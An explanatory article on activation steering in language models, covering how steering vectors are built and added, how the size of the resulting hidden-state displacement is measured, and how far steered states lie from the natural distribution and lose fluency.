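# How far steering moves a language model's hidden states, and what the move costs in fluency

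## What does activation steering do to a hidden state?

Activation steering changes the behaviour of a large language model while it runs, without changing its weights or the prompt. The user adds a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to the model's intermediate calculations. A suitable vector can make the text more joyful or ruder, or make it keep returning to weddings. The method needs no training, and a single number controls its strength. If the strength is too high, sentences stop making sense, and at the extreme the model produces gibberish.

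Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced the method in its present form in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (2023), and called it activation addition. They ran a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted one set of intermediate values from the other. They then added a multiple of the difference to the model's intermediate values while it processed a third prompt. Earlier researchers had searched for such vectors by gradient descent, a slow numerical optimisation, but activation addition needed only one run of the model per prompt.

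### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write text, a program picks one token using these probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again.

Inside the model each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers (also called blocks). GPT-2-XL, an older model common in this research, has 48 layers and Llama 2 7B has 32. Each layer has two parts: attention, which carries information from one token position to another, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on:

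h ← h + attention(norm(h))

h ← h + feedforward(norm(h))

Here h is the vector for one token and "norm" is a rescaling step. The running sum is called the residual stream. Its value for one token after a given layer is that token's hidden state, which many papers call an activation. A hidden state in GPT-2-XL is a list of 1,600 numbers. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies two Llama models, whose hidden states have 2,048 and 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model rescales the final hidden state, multiplies it by a matrix to get one score per vocabulary token, and converts the scores into probabilities.

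Steering is possible for two reasons. First, layers add to the stream instead of overwriting it, so a vector inserted at layer 20 stays in the sum through to the output unless later layers add something that cancels it. Second, models seem to encode many high-level concepts as directions in the space of hidden states, so that moving along one direction makes a text more about cruelty, for example, whatever else it is about. Researchers call this second idea the linear representation hypothesis, and the success of steering is part of the evidence for it.

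### Building the vector and adding it

The commonest recipe is the difference of means. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, followed it with fairly large samples. For a concept such as "joy", they had a chat model write 500 texts that express the concept unmistakably. For contrast they used either 500 texts expressing the opposite or 500 texts that the model to be steered wrote from an empty prompt. They then ran all the texts through that model, recorded the hidden states at one chosen layer, and averaged them over the tokens of each text and over the texts of each set. With μ₊ for the average over the joyful texts and μ₋ for the average over the others, the steering vector is

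v = μ₊ − μ₋

The subtraction removes whatever both sets have in common, such as being English prose. It leaves the concept and anything else that differs between the two sets on average (texts about joy may be shorter, or have more exclamation marks). The method does not need much data. Taimeskhanov and colleagues got working vectors from only ten texts on each side.

Steering itself is one line of arithmetic:

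h ← h + αv

The number α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes the hidden state toward the concept, and a negative α pushes it away. The displacement is αv, the change to the hidden state at the steered layer.

Papers differ in the layer at which they add the steering vector. Turner and colleagues reported that middle layers work best, though the effect of their wedding vector in GPT-2-XL peaked as early as layer 6. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports steering at layer 16 in Llama-3.1-8B and mostly at layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses layer 40 so that the vector has half the network left to act on.

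Experiments also differ in which tokens they steer. The layer-40 experiment added the vector at every token position during generation. Taimeskhanov and colleagues added it at every position of the prompt, and Turner and colleagues added it only at the first few. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) steered only the final token of the input, but in all layers at once.

The value of α alone is therefore a poor guide to how far steering moves a hidden state. In the personality study, text stayed coherent up to an α of 0.4 in either direction and became gibberish beyond that. Turner and colleagues typically searched between 3 and 20, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues plotted strengths up to 200. Part of the gap must come from the number of layers and tokens steered, and part comes from the length of v, which depends on the model, the layer and the texts. Some researchers first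 rescale v to length one, as in the layer-40 experiment, so that α is the length of the displacement. Others leave v as the subtraction gave it, so the same α can move a hidden state much farther in one paper than in another.

### What the next layer receives

A layer does not work on the raw hidden state. Before attention, and again before the feed-forward network, the model rescales a copy of it, and in most current open models the rescaling step is RMSNorm, short for root mean square normalisation. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed it as a cheaper version of an older step, LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean. For a vector x with n entries, RMSNorm computes

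RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + xₙ²) / n)

and then replaces each entry xᵢ by gᵢ · xᵢ / RMS(x), where gᵢ is a multiplier that the model acquired in training. If every entry of x doubles, RMS(x) doubles too, and the output stays exactly the same. So the overall length of a hidden state drops out at this step and only its direction gets through. A proof in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) puts the same fact geometrically: whatever goes in, the output lies on one fixed ellipsoid, whose shape depends only on the multipliers.

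This has an odd consequence for steering, which a made-up hidden state with two entries can show. Let h = (3, 4), let the steering vector be v = (1, 0), and set the multipliers to 1. Adding v doesn't change the second entry, so that entry can stand for everything the prompt contributed that is unrelated to the concept.

| α | Hidden state after steering | After RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 4) | (0.85, 1.13) |
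| 10 | (13, 4) | (1.35, 0.42) |
| 100 | (103, 4) | (1.41, 0.05) |

The second entry stays at 4 in the residual stream. In the rescaled copy that the next layer uses, it shrinks to about a twentieth of its old size, because RMSNorm divides it by the root mean square of all the entries, which the steering vector has inflated. Steering therefore adds the concept and shrinks everything else in the next layer's input. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that if every position carries the steering vector, then as α grows without bound, the model's output probabilities approach values that don't depend on the prompt.

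### Moderate and excessive strength

Turner and colleagues published two results that show the problem on a small scale. They built a vector from the prompts "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly", added it before layer 20 of GPT-2-XL, and had the model continue the words "I went up to my friend and said". Without steering, the model continues with "I'm sorry, I can't help you." With α at 4, the continuation begins "I'm going to talk about the wedding in this episode of Wedding Season", which is a little strange but grammatical and on topic. With α at 100, the output still mentions weddings but drops the friend and the conversation. The model produces a broken sentence containing the phrase "the being of it", followed by "This is the wedding that I'm not even thinking about anymore."

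One pair of outputs is weak evidence, especially since Turner and colleagues chose their showcase examples as the best of three attempts, but larger experiments had similar results. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested strengths from 1 to 20 on a range of personas and used automated judges to score the answers. For most personas, the target trait grew stronger at first, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then weakened, though a few formatting and style traits kept growing at higher strengths. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and ended near zero. *Steering at the Source* found that the direction of steering also matters, because coherence collapsed earlier and more steeply when the model was steered toward an extreme persona than toward neutral answers.

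### Cross-entropy, perplexity and KL divergence

To compare thousands of outputs, researchers often use three related quantities, all computed from the probabilities that a model assigns to the next token.

Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts a given text. It is the average of −ln p over all positions in the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token given probability 1 adds zero, and an improbable token adds a lot. Perplexity is e raised to the cross-entropy, which puts the same information on a more readable scale. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens.

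Suppose the prompt is "My sister", the continuation is "is getting married tomorrow", and each word is one token. The probabilities here, for an unsteered model and for the same model steered with a strong wedding vector, are invented.

| Token | p, unsteered | −ln p | p, steered | −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is | 1/2 | 0.69 | 1/16 | 2.77 |
| getting | 1/8 | 2.08 | 1/32 | 3.47 |
| married | 1/4 | 1.39 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
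| tomorrow | 1/4 | 1.39 | 1/4 | 1.39 |
| Cross-entropy (average) | | 1.39 | | 2.08 |
| Perplexity | | 4 | | 8 |

The ratio of steered to unsteered perplexity is 2. Steering made "married" twice as likely, as intended, but it made the sentence as a whole less likely, because the model now assigns lower probability to the ordinary connecting words. Turner and colleagues used this ratio to check their method on sentences about weddings and on sentences about other things.

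KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares two probability distributions directly and needs no reference text. For an unsteered distribution p and a steered distribution q over the next token, it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p · ln(p / q)

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. Take the position right after "My sister" and pretend the vocabulary has only four tokens: "is", "has", "was" and "wedding". The unsteered model gives them 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The steered model gives them 1/16, 1/16, 1/8 and 3/4. The four terms of the sum are then 1.04, 0.35, 0 and −0.22, and the divergence is about 1.16. If steering had changed nothing, it would be zero. The order matters: with p and q exchanged, the sum comes to about 1.13.

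KL divergence is the extra cross-entropy that the steered model incurs on text that follows the unsteered model's distribution. If the next token followed that distribution, the average cross-entropy at this position would be 1.21 for the unsteered model and 2.38 for the steered one. The difference, up to rounding, is the KL divergence of 1.16. KL divergence measures every change, wanted or unwanted. A model that switches cleanly to talking about weddings also has a large divergence, so a large value alone doesn't prove that the writing is bad.

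### The usual explanation

The standard explanation for why a large displacement ruins the text is that training fitted each layer to the hidden states that earlier layers produce on ordinary text, which make up the natural distribution. Layer 21 never received a hidden state with a hundred wedding vectors added to it during training. On this account, a small displacement leaves the state among those the later layers can process properly, but a large one moves it to where they weren't trained to work, which leads to errors. Luo and colleagues start from this explanation, writing that larger interventions push hidden states off the "activation manifold", the region where natural states are supposed to lie, and that fluency suffers. Their paper also prints samples of steered text stuck in loops.

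The explanation is plausible, but it makes two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that strongly steered states are improbable under the natural distribution, by some explicit measure. The second is that this improbability harms the text. A correlation between improbability and damage would not be enough to establish the second claim, because raising α increases both the distance from natural states and the damage, and so would produce a correlation even if neither caused the other.

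At least one rival explanation, already visible in the RMSNorm arithmetic above, is that a large displacement drowns out what the prompt contributed. That would hurt the output even if the steered state were perfectly natural. Suppose steering moved a hidden state exactly onto one that the model produces in the middle of a real wedding speech. The state would be natural by any measure, but it would be wrong for a sentence about going up to a friend, and the next word could easily be nonsense. To separate the two explanations, we need states that are far from the original yet natural, or unnatural states that still preserve what the prompt contributed.

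## How is the size of the displacement measured?

To test whether distance from natural states causes the damage, we need a way to measure that distance. The steering strength α is not enough, because the displacement also depends on the length of the steering vector. (Length here means L2 length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so the vector (3, 4) has length 5.) We also need to compare the length of the displacement with that of the original hidden state. A displacement of length 50 is five times as long as a hidden state of length 10, but only 5% as long as one of length 1,000.

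*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), which compares steering across model families, criticizes the usual practice of reporting results without rescaling the steering vectors. Its vectors push a model toward a concept such as Paris, and the effect is how much more probable Paris-related tokens become relative to Tokyo-related ones. Without rescaling, a larger effect in one model could just mean that the model was pushed harder.

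### Hidden states get longer with depth

*Angular Steering* (2025), which proposes rotating hidden states instead of adding to them, found that the length of hidden states grows exponentially with depth in every model it tested. The paper attributes this growth to what each layer adds to the residual stream. In GPT-2-XL, the length grows by about 4.5 per cent per layer on average, so over 40 layers it increases nearly sixfold. Relative to the hidden state, a displacement of fixed length is therefore about one-sixth as large at layer 45 as at layer 5.

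The growth also differs between models, even within one family, according to *Angular Steering*, and hidden states tend to be longer in larger models. So a value of α that works at one layer of one model may do nothing at another layer and ruin the text at a third. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), which had to compare methods across three models, gives this as its reason for abandoning a fixed α.

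Within a single layer, lengths vary much less. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured the hidden state of the last token in 5,918 question-and-answer pairs and divided the standard deviation of the lengths by their mean. After the first three layers, this ratio was at most 0.085 in the paper's four main models and at most 0.146 in all eight that it checked. At 0.085, if the mean length is 100, a token two standard deviations from the mean has a length of 83 or 117. (Gemma models vary more than Llama and Qwen models, as *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found.)

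Both papers looked only at last tokens, and the hidden state at the first token of a text can be much longer. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports that at layer 7 of Gemma-3-12b, the hidden state at the first position is about 11 times the usual length. Including it raises the layer's mean length, so a steering strength expressed as a fraction of that mean understates the push on ordinary tokens. For example, if a researcher averages over 20-token prompts and the first token's hidden state is 11 times as long as each of the others, the mean is 1.5 times the ordinary length and the push is understated by a third. Leaving the first token out of the average avoids the problem.

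### One displacement under several measures

For example, a hidden state h has length 100 and a steering vector v̂ has length one. The concept score, which is the cosine between them, starts at 0.05, so they are almost at right angles. The projection of h onto the steering direction, or the part of its length along v̂, is then 100 × 0.05 = 5. The next step is to steer with α = 50.

The displacement has length 50, and its relative strength is 50/100 = 0.5. Steering raises the projection from 5 to 55 and leaves everything at right angles to v̂ as it was. The new length follows from

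‖h + αv̂‖² = ‖h‖² + 2α(h·v̂) + α² = 10,000 + 500 + 2,500 = 13,000

which makes it about 114, a norm ratio of 1.14. The new concept score is 55/114, or about 0.48. In degrees, h started 87 degrees away from the steering direction and ended 61 degrees away from it, so it turned by about 26 degrees. Many papers report the cosine between the old and the new state instead of the angle, which here is 0.90.

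We can apply the same vector at the same α to a hidden state of length 300 that also starts with a concept score of 0.05.

| Measure | Length 100 | Length 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the displacement | 50 | 50 |
| Relative strength (own length) | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| New length | 114 | 307 |
| Norm ratio | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| New concept score | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Angle moved | 26° | 9° |

Both hidden states moved by 50, but the one that was about three times as long turned only about a third as far. Ordinary tokens at the same layer seldom differ this much in length, but states from distant layers can. At GPT-2-XL's rate of growth, hidden states triple in length over about 25 layers.

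The length of the displacement is exact and easy to compute, but it ignores the hidden state altogether. Relative strength corrects this, and it comes in two versions. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* divides by a typical length for the layer, so every token gets the same displacement. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* divides by the token's own length:

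h ← h + α‖h‖v̂

Under this rule, α = 0.5 gives the state of length 300 a displacement of 150. The state and its displacement are then both three times as long as in the shorter case, so the norm ratio, the concept score and the angle all match the first column. RMSNorm is another reason to prefer this rule, because if the longer state is the shorter one tripled, the next layer's attention receives the same input after steering in both cases.

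Relative strength still doesn't account for direction. A displacement half as long as the hidden state turns the state by about 27 degrees if the two are at right angles. If they lie along the same line, the state doesn't turn, but it becomes 1.5 times as long when the displacement points the same way and half as long when it points the opposite way.

The norm ratio measures how much the hidden state's length changes, and the angle measures how far its direction turns. A method that rotates the state therefore has a norm ratio of exactly 1, however large the rotation. Both measures need only the state before and after the intervention, so they also work for methods that don't add a vector. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* could put four additive methods on one scale of relative strength, but it had no equivalent setting for a method that rotates the state or for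 two others that blend it with a transformed copy. Neither the norm ratio nor the angle shows which way the state moved, so they can't distinguish a 26-degree turn toward joy from a 26-degree turn in a random direction.

The concept score does show movement toward the target. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* uses it to set the strength: the experimenter chooses a target score γ and calibrates a single parameter until the average score over the data reaches it. The drawback is that the score can't exceed 1, so its upper end compresses very large displacements into a narrow range. For a state of length n with starting score s, the required strength is

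α = n · (√(1 − s²) · γ / √(1 − γ²) − s)

For the state of length 100 above, γ = 0.48 takes an α of about 50, γ = 0.9 takes about 200, and γ = 0.99 takes about 700. The hidden state's length grows to 114, 229 and 708, respectively. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 is a small change in concept score, but it adds about 500 to the displacement. The formula fits the finding in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* that adding a vector lengthened the states only mildly at low and moderate targets and much more at high ones.

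### Standard deviations along the steering direction

The measures so far compare the displacement with the hidden state itself. Another compares it with how much hidden states vary along the steering direction on ordinary text. Suppose the projection onto v̂ has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 10. A shift of 50 is then five standard deviations and moves the state of length 100 from an average projection to one that ordinary text would almost never produce. If the standard deviation were 60, the same shift would be within normal variation, although the numbers in the table above would not change.

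Inference-time intervention, a steering method that Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, already scaled its vectors by the standard deviation along the direction, though it applied them to the outputs of selected attention components and not to the residual stream. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, used the unit for a target position. They collected honest and dishonest answers from Llama-3.3-70B and computed the mean μ⁺ and standard deviation σ⁺ of the honest answers' projections. One of their methods then moves a token's projection to

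μ⁺ + ασ⁺

but only if the token lies on the dishonest side of a boundary between the two groups. With α = 0, the token lands at the honest average. With α = 2, it lands two standard deviations beyond it. Because the method fixes where tokens end up, tokens that start in different places get displacements of different lengths.

For plain addition, Herbster and colleagues used a different unit, the gap between the average honest and the average dishonest projection. They scaled the steering vector so that α = 1 shifts a state by exactly this gap. An unscaled difference of means works similarly, because adding μ₊ − μ₋ once to the average contrast state gives the average concept state. In papers that leave the vector unscaled, α therefore measures the shift in multiples of the gap between the two sets of texts, but it doesn't show how large that gap is compared with the hidden state.

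The standard deviation depends on which hidden states are used to compute it. Herbster and colleagues used states averaged over whole responses, which vary less than the states of individual tokens. Their standard deviation is therefore probably smaller than one computed from individual token states, which are the states that steering moves. The measure also covers only one direction. Comparing a hidden state with natural variation in every direction requires a measure such as the Mahalanobis distance.

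### How large the displacements are in practice

Papers differ on how much strength steering takes, even when they use the same measure. Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, used strengths at the lower end of the range. They built an art installation in which Llama-3.2-3B endlessly continues Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon* and is steered to make the prose calmer or stormier. An artist rated every paragraph of the novella on the Beaufort wind scale, and the steering vector was the difference of means between the calm paragraphs and the stormy ones.

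To find good settings, Wei and colleagues tried eight relative strengths, between 0.05 and 0.5 of the layer's mean length, at each of the model's 28 layers. For each of the 224 combinations, they generated 20 short continuations by steering ten passages of the novella in both directions. They added the vector only at the last token at each step of generation. Steering worked best in the middle layers at moderate to high strengths, but these settings also reduced coherence, which a judge model rated from 1 to 5. Conrad's own passages averaged 4.91, compared with 3.5 for the eight settings chosen for the installation. At some of the strongest settings, the judge model gave no rating.

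Luo and colleagues, by contrast, say that the steering vector often needs to be about as long as the hidden state or longer. Their main experiment used relative strengths from 0.2 to 2.0 at a middle layer of Llama 8B, where hidden states had a mean length of 11.6, so the longest displacement was about 23. The table converts these ranges into the other measures to show how much they differ. It assumes that the displacement is at right angles to the hidden state and that the state has the layer's mean length.

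| Relative strength | Norm ratio | Angle moved | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 3° | lowest in Wei and colleagues |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 27° | highest in Wei and colleagues |
| 1.0 | 1.41 | 45° | highest in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* |
| 2.0 | 2.24 | 63° | highest in Luo and colleagues |

At a relative strength of 2.0, the steered state points more toward the concept than toward anything the prompt put there.

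Part of the disagreement probably comes from the task. Wei and colleagues started from a sea story and changed its weather, while Luo and colleagues often had to force an unrelated subject into an answer, such as changes in statistics into travel advice about Okinawa. Luo and colleagues also used different vectors, drawing 500 directions at random from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks hidden states into many thousands of candidate features. The autoencoder has one set of weights for detecting a feature and another for writing it back, and the two don't always match, so adding a direction may not produce the concept in its description. This can't be the whole explanation, because Luo and colleagues also used strengths from 1.0 to 2.0 with an ordinary difference-of-means vector for positive sentiment.

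The two groups also accepted different amounts of damage to the text. Wei and colleagues excluded every setting with an average coherence of 2.5 or below. In the feature experiment of Luo and colleagues, fluency had already fallen to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 2 at a relative strength of 0.8. They had reason to steer more strongly, since they were testing a method for repairing steered states, and the method helped most at strengths of 1.0 and above. When they write that steering "needs" such lengths, they mean the lengths required to make the concept appear, and displacements that large can still ruin the text.

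### Comparing the displacement with natural variation

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) compared their displacements directly with the differences between natural hidden states. They asked Gemma 3 27B to rate its confidence in its own answers with phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Steering at the newline token right after the answer raised or lowered the ratings, but steering at the next token, their control position, had no effect.

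To rule out general disruption as the cause of the changed ratings, the researchers took hidden states at layer 25 from 3,000 trials and measured their natural range of variation, using the cosine and norm ratio between pairs of trials at the same token position. They then computed the same two measures between original and altered states for steering, patching and noising. The steering displacements were 6 and 15 per cent of the typical hidden-state length at that layer. Patching restores an original hidden state in a run where the researchers have corrupted the answer, and its row compares the original state with the corrupted one. Noising replaces the state with an average over other trials. The ranges below cover both token positions.

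| Comparison | Cosine | Norm ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Steering at 6% | 0.998–0.999 | 0.96–1.04 |
| Steering at 15% | 0.992–0.995 | 0.91–1.10 |
| Patching | 0.999 | 0.94–0.98 |
| Noising | 0.999 | 0.995–0.999 |
| Natural pairs, newline (5th–95th percentile) | 0.998–1.000 | 0.90–1.10 |
| Natural pairs, control (5th–95th percentile) | 0.997–1.000 | 0.90–1.11 |

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that all the interventions stayed well within the natural range. The norm ratios support this, though at 15 per cent they come close to the edges of that range. The cosines at 15 per cent don't support it, because they all lie below the 5th percentile of natural pairs. The stronger steering turned the states by about 6 or 7 degrees, a cosine of about 0.99, while 95 per cent of natural pairs differ by less than about 4 degrees. At these positions, the hidden states for entirely different questions are usually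 more alike than a state is before and after the stronger steering.

The norm ratios also show why relative strength isn't a sufficient measure of displacement. A displacement of 15 per cent at right angles to the hidden state would make the state only about 1 per cent longer. Steering toward high confidence at the newline made it 9 per cent shorter, which implies a cosine of about −0.65 between the steering vector and the hidden state. A large part of the displacement therefore changed the state's length. Kumaran and colleagues also steered at 30 per cent, which this check didn't cover. With the same cosine, the norm ratio there would be about 0.84, well below the natural range.

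The control position provides their stronger argument that the size of a displacement doesn't by itself determine its effect. Steering moved the states there about as much as at the newline, but only steering at the newline changed the ratings. Patching showed the same pattern. The original and corrupted states had a cosine of 0.999 at both positions, but restoring the original recovered 24.3 per cent of the lost confidence at the newline and −1.4 per cent at the control position.

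However, the control doesn't prove that the steered states at the newline were natural. Later tokens may make little use of the control position when the model produces a rating, so even a badly distorted state there might not harm the rating. The experiment also measured confidence ratings, not the quality of longer text. The cosine and norm ratio can't detect a displacement of ordinary size in a direction along which natural states hardly vary.

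## When does a steered state lie outside the natural distribution?

To detect such a displacement, we need to know how natural states are distributed and what counts as falling outside that distribution. Papers tend to conflate three claims about a steered state: that it is improbable under the natural distribution, that it lies off a lower-dimensional surface containing the natural states, and that no prompt could produce it exactly.

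In a made-up model whose hidden states have only three entries, one of these claims can be true while another is false. Across the model's natural states, the first two entries have mean zero and standard deviations of 20 and 1, and the third entry is always zero. The natural states therefore lie on a plane, which is this model's activation manifold.

| State | Improbable? | Off the plane? |
|---|---|---|
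| (10, 0, 0) | No, half a standard deviation from the centre | No |
| (0, 10, 0) | Yes, ten standard deviations from the centre | No |
| (0, 0, 0.01) | Yes, natural states never leave the plane | Yes, by 0.01 |

The state (0, 10, 0) is on the manifold but extremely improbable. The state (0, 0, 0.01) is off the manifold, but so close to it that the next layer would probably produce nearly the same output as for (0, 0, 0). Probably no prompt produces exactly any of these three states, because the number of prompts is limited and their states are scattered points on the plane.

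Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made a similar distinction in real models. They added artificial units to four language models to detect interventions that push the model's internal values out of their usual range. Half the units respond when a value moves too far along directions in which natural values vary a lot, and the other half respond to movement along directions in which natural values hardly vary.

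All three claims also depend on which states count as natural. Luo and colleagues recorded states from web documents at every token except the start marker. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) used only states from the last token of prompts on which the model already showed the target behaviour. A state from the middle of a recipe could be natural by the first standard but far outside the distribution by the second.

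### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance expresses how far a state is from the average natural state in standard deviations instead of raw length. Let μ be the mean of the natural states and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. Then

d(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

If the directions vary independently, we can compute this by hand: divide the shift along each direction by the standard deviation there, square the results, add them up and take the square root. In the flat cloud, a move of length 10 from the centre gives 10/20 = 0.5 along the first direction and 10/1 = 10 along the second. (Along the third direction the formula fails, because the standard deviation is zero.)

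The covariance matrix also makes the distance larger for unusual combinations of entries. Suppose two entries each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The state (1, 1) has a distance of about 1.0, while (1, −1) has a distance of about 4.5, even though each entry is only one standard deviation from its mean in both states.

For a Gaussian distribution, the probability density at Mahalanobis distance d from the centre is proportional to exp(−d²/2). At a distance of 0.5 the density is 88 per cent of its value at the centre, and at a distance of 10 it is about 2 × 10⁻²² of that value. *Genesis Steering* (2026), which derives an optimal steering vector, makes the weaker assumption that all states at the same Mahalanobis distance have the same natural density, however that density falls off with distance. This still requires the natural states to form a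 single ellipsoidal cloud.

### Ten standard deviations can disappear among 4,096 dimensions

An extreme deviation in one direction can be hard to detect from the total distance, because ordinary deviations in thousands of other directions also add to it. A hidden state in Llama 8B has 4,096 dimensions. If natural states followed a Gaussian distribution, each direction would contribute 1 to the squared distance on average, so a typical state would have a squared distance of about 4,096 and a distance of about 64, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7.

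Shifting the state by ten standard deviations along one direction adds 100 to its squared distance from the mean, on average, which raises the distance to √4,196, or about 64.8. We would never see a state this far along the steering direction in natural text, but its overall distance is only about one standard deviation above average.

Vogels and colleagues count a state as in-distribution if its distance is below the 95th percentile of the distances of natural states. In the 4,096-dimensional example, this threshold would be about 65.2, and roughly 70 per cent of the states shifted by ten standard deviations would fall below it.

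Partly for this reason, Vogels and colleagues apply principal component analysis (PCA) before computing the distance. PCA finds the directions along which a set of states varies most, and they keep only the positions along those directions. If ten directions remained and the steering direction was one of them, a typical distance would be about 3 and the 95th percentile about 4.3. The same shift would raise the distance to about 10.5, far above that percentile. PCA also makes the covariance matrix easier to estimate. Without it, the matrix for states with 4,096 entries contains about 8.4 million different numbers, and it has no inverse if it is estimated from fewer than 4,096 states.

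The drawback of PCA is that it discards the directions in which natural states vary least, where a displacement of a given length is most unusual. Vogels and colleagues argue that the directions they keep will include the one that matters if the target behaviour causes more variation than everything else does. That is an assumption about the data, though it may hold for a strong contrast. Liu and Chen keep 200 directions and add a penalty for whatever part of the state falls outside them, scaled by the smallest variance among the 200. This penalty is too lenient because the discarded directions have even smaller variances, but it does count displacement along them.

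A small distance doesn't guarantee a natural state either. In the same Gaussian, more than 99 per cent of states lie at a distance of 62 to 66 from the mean. The density is highest at the mean, but natural states are never near it. The average of 100 independent states is only about 6.4 from the mean, so it passes any upper threshold on distance, although the model would never produce it. In their noising experiment, Kumaran and colleagues replaced hidden states with this kind of average.

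A steered state can have a normal length and still lie outside the natural distribution. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* treats hidden states as points on a sphere, because their lengths at one layer are very similar, and restores the original length after steering. But that sphere is centred on zero, while the shell in the Gaussian example is centred on the mean. The averaged states of Kumaran and colleagues had norm ratios of at least 0.995, so their lengths were normal even if they were much too close to the mean.

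### Distance from a manifold

Hidden states have thousands of entries but may vary in far fewer independent ways, which is the idea behind the activation manifold. If the manifold is flat, PCA can estimate it. We keep the leading directions, project a state onto them, and measure what is left over, called the residual. A steered state with a large residual has moved in a direction along which natural states vary little.

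If natural states lie on a curved manifold, the distance from it has to be measured locally. One option is the nearest-neighbour distance, which is the distance from a steered state to the closest natural state in a reference collection. It makes no assumption about the manifold's shape, but it depends on the size of the collection, since a billion reference states will contain closer neighbours than a thousand. The distance is therefore meaningful only when compared with the distances from other natural states to the same collection. Another option is local PCA, which takes the 30 nearest natural states, finds the directions that account for 95 per cent of their variance, and measures how far the steered state lies from the flat patch spanned by those directions.

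Thirty points can't span more than 29 directions around their mean. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random displacement has less than 1 per cent of its squared length inside such a patch, so the local residual is nearly the same as the full distance from the patch's centre. Liu and Chen's results fit this. They scored thousands of altered states with several measures and compared one group of interventions with the rest, using the probability that a random member of the group gets the higher distance. In GPT-2's pronoun task with the simplest planted units, this probability was 0.38 for nearest-neighbour distance and also 0.38 for local PCA. For Mahalanobis distance it was 0.69. So the same group tended to be closer to natural states than the rest by two measures and farther away by the third. (The group consisted of interventions that produced the right answer through a planted pathway,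 which is a question of harmful divergence, not of distance as such.)

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, gave a simple proof that even a state that combines coordinates from two natural states can be unnatural. Suppose the natural states of one class fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the second coordinate of its topmost point gives a state √2 · r from the centre, which is outside the disc. The same can happen with any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

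Grant and colleagues call the disc a manifold, even though it has as many dimensions as the space around it. They use "off-manifold" to mean outside the natural region, whether or not that region has fewer dimensions than the surrounding space. Papers on steering often use the term this loosely too.

Grant and colleagues also checked three common interventions on real models. One of them, mean-difference patching, moves states along the difference between two averages, much as steering does. They compared the altered states with natural ones using the Earth Mover's Distance, the smallest average distance that the states in one set must move to turn it into the other. For all three interventions, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural states. The researchers add that this doesn't make the methods invalid, and mean-difference patching changed the model's answers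 as intended.

### More than one cloud

A single Gaussian also fails if natural states form separate clusters. Suppose that along some direction half the natural states lie around −10 and half around +10, each group with a standard deviation of 1. The overall mean is 0 and the overall standard deviation is about 10. A state at 0 then has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, the lowest possible, even though it is ten within-group standard deviations from the center of either group. Steering from one group toward the other would move states into the gap between them.

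Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fitted a model that allows for many clusters, called a mixture of factor analysers. It assigns each hidden state the density

p(h) = Σₖ πₖ · N(h; μₖ, WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ)

Each k is one region of the space, with centre μₖ and a share πₖ of the natural states. N is the Gaussian density. The matrix Wₖ holds the main directions in which states vary within region k, and Ψ adds a little independent noise to every entry of the state. The researchers trained versions with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, each on 100 million hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-2-2B.

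Some regions were narrow, such as one for the token "National" in different contexts, and others covered a broad theme such as films. The same steering displacement can therefore be ordinary in one region and not occur naturally in another. A shift toward a different film genre may follow one of the main directions in which the film region varies, but the region for "National" may not vary in that direction at all.

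The mixture also gives "lower-dimensional" a more exact meaning. Each region has only ten main directions, but the noise term lets a state deviate slightly in all the others without becoming impossible, so leaving the manifold is a matter of degree. Shafran and colleagues chose ten as a practical compromise between accuracy and the resources needed for training, so it doesn't measure how many dimensions natural states have. They built the mixture to find concepts and steer with them, but its formula would also give a density for any steered state.

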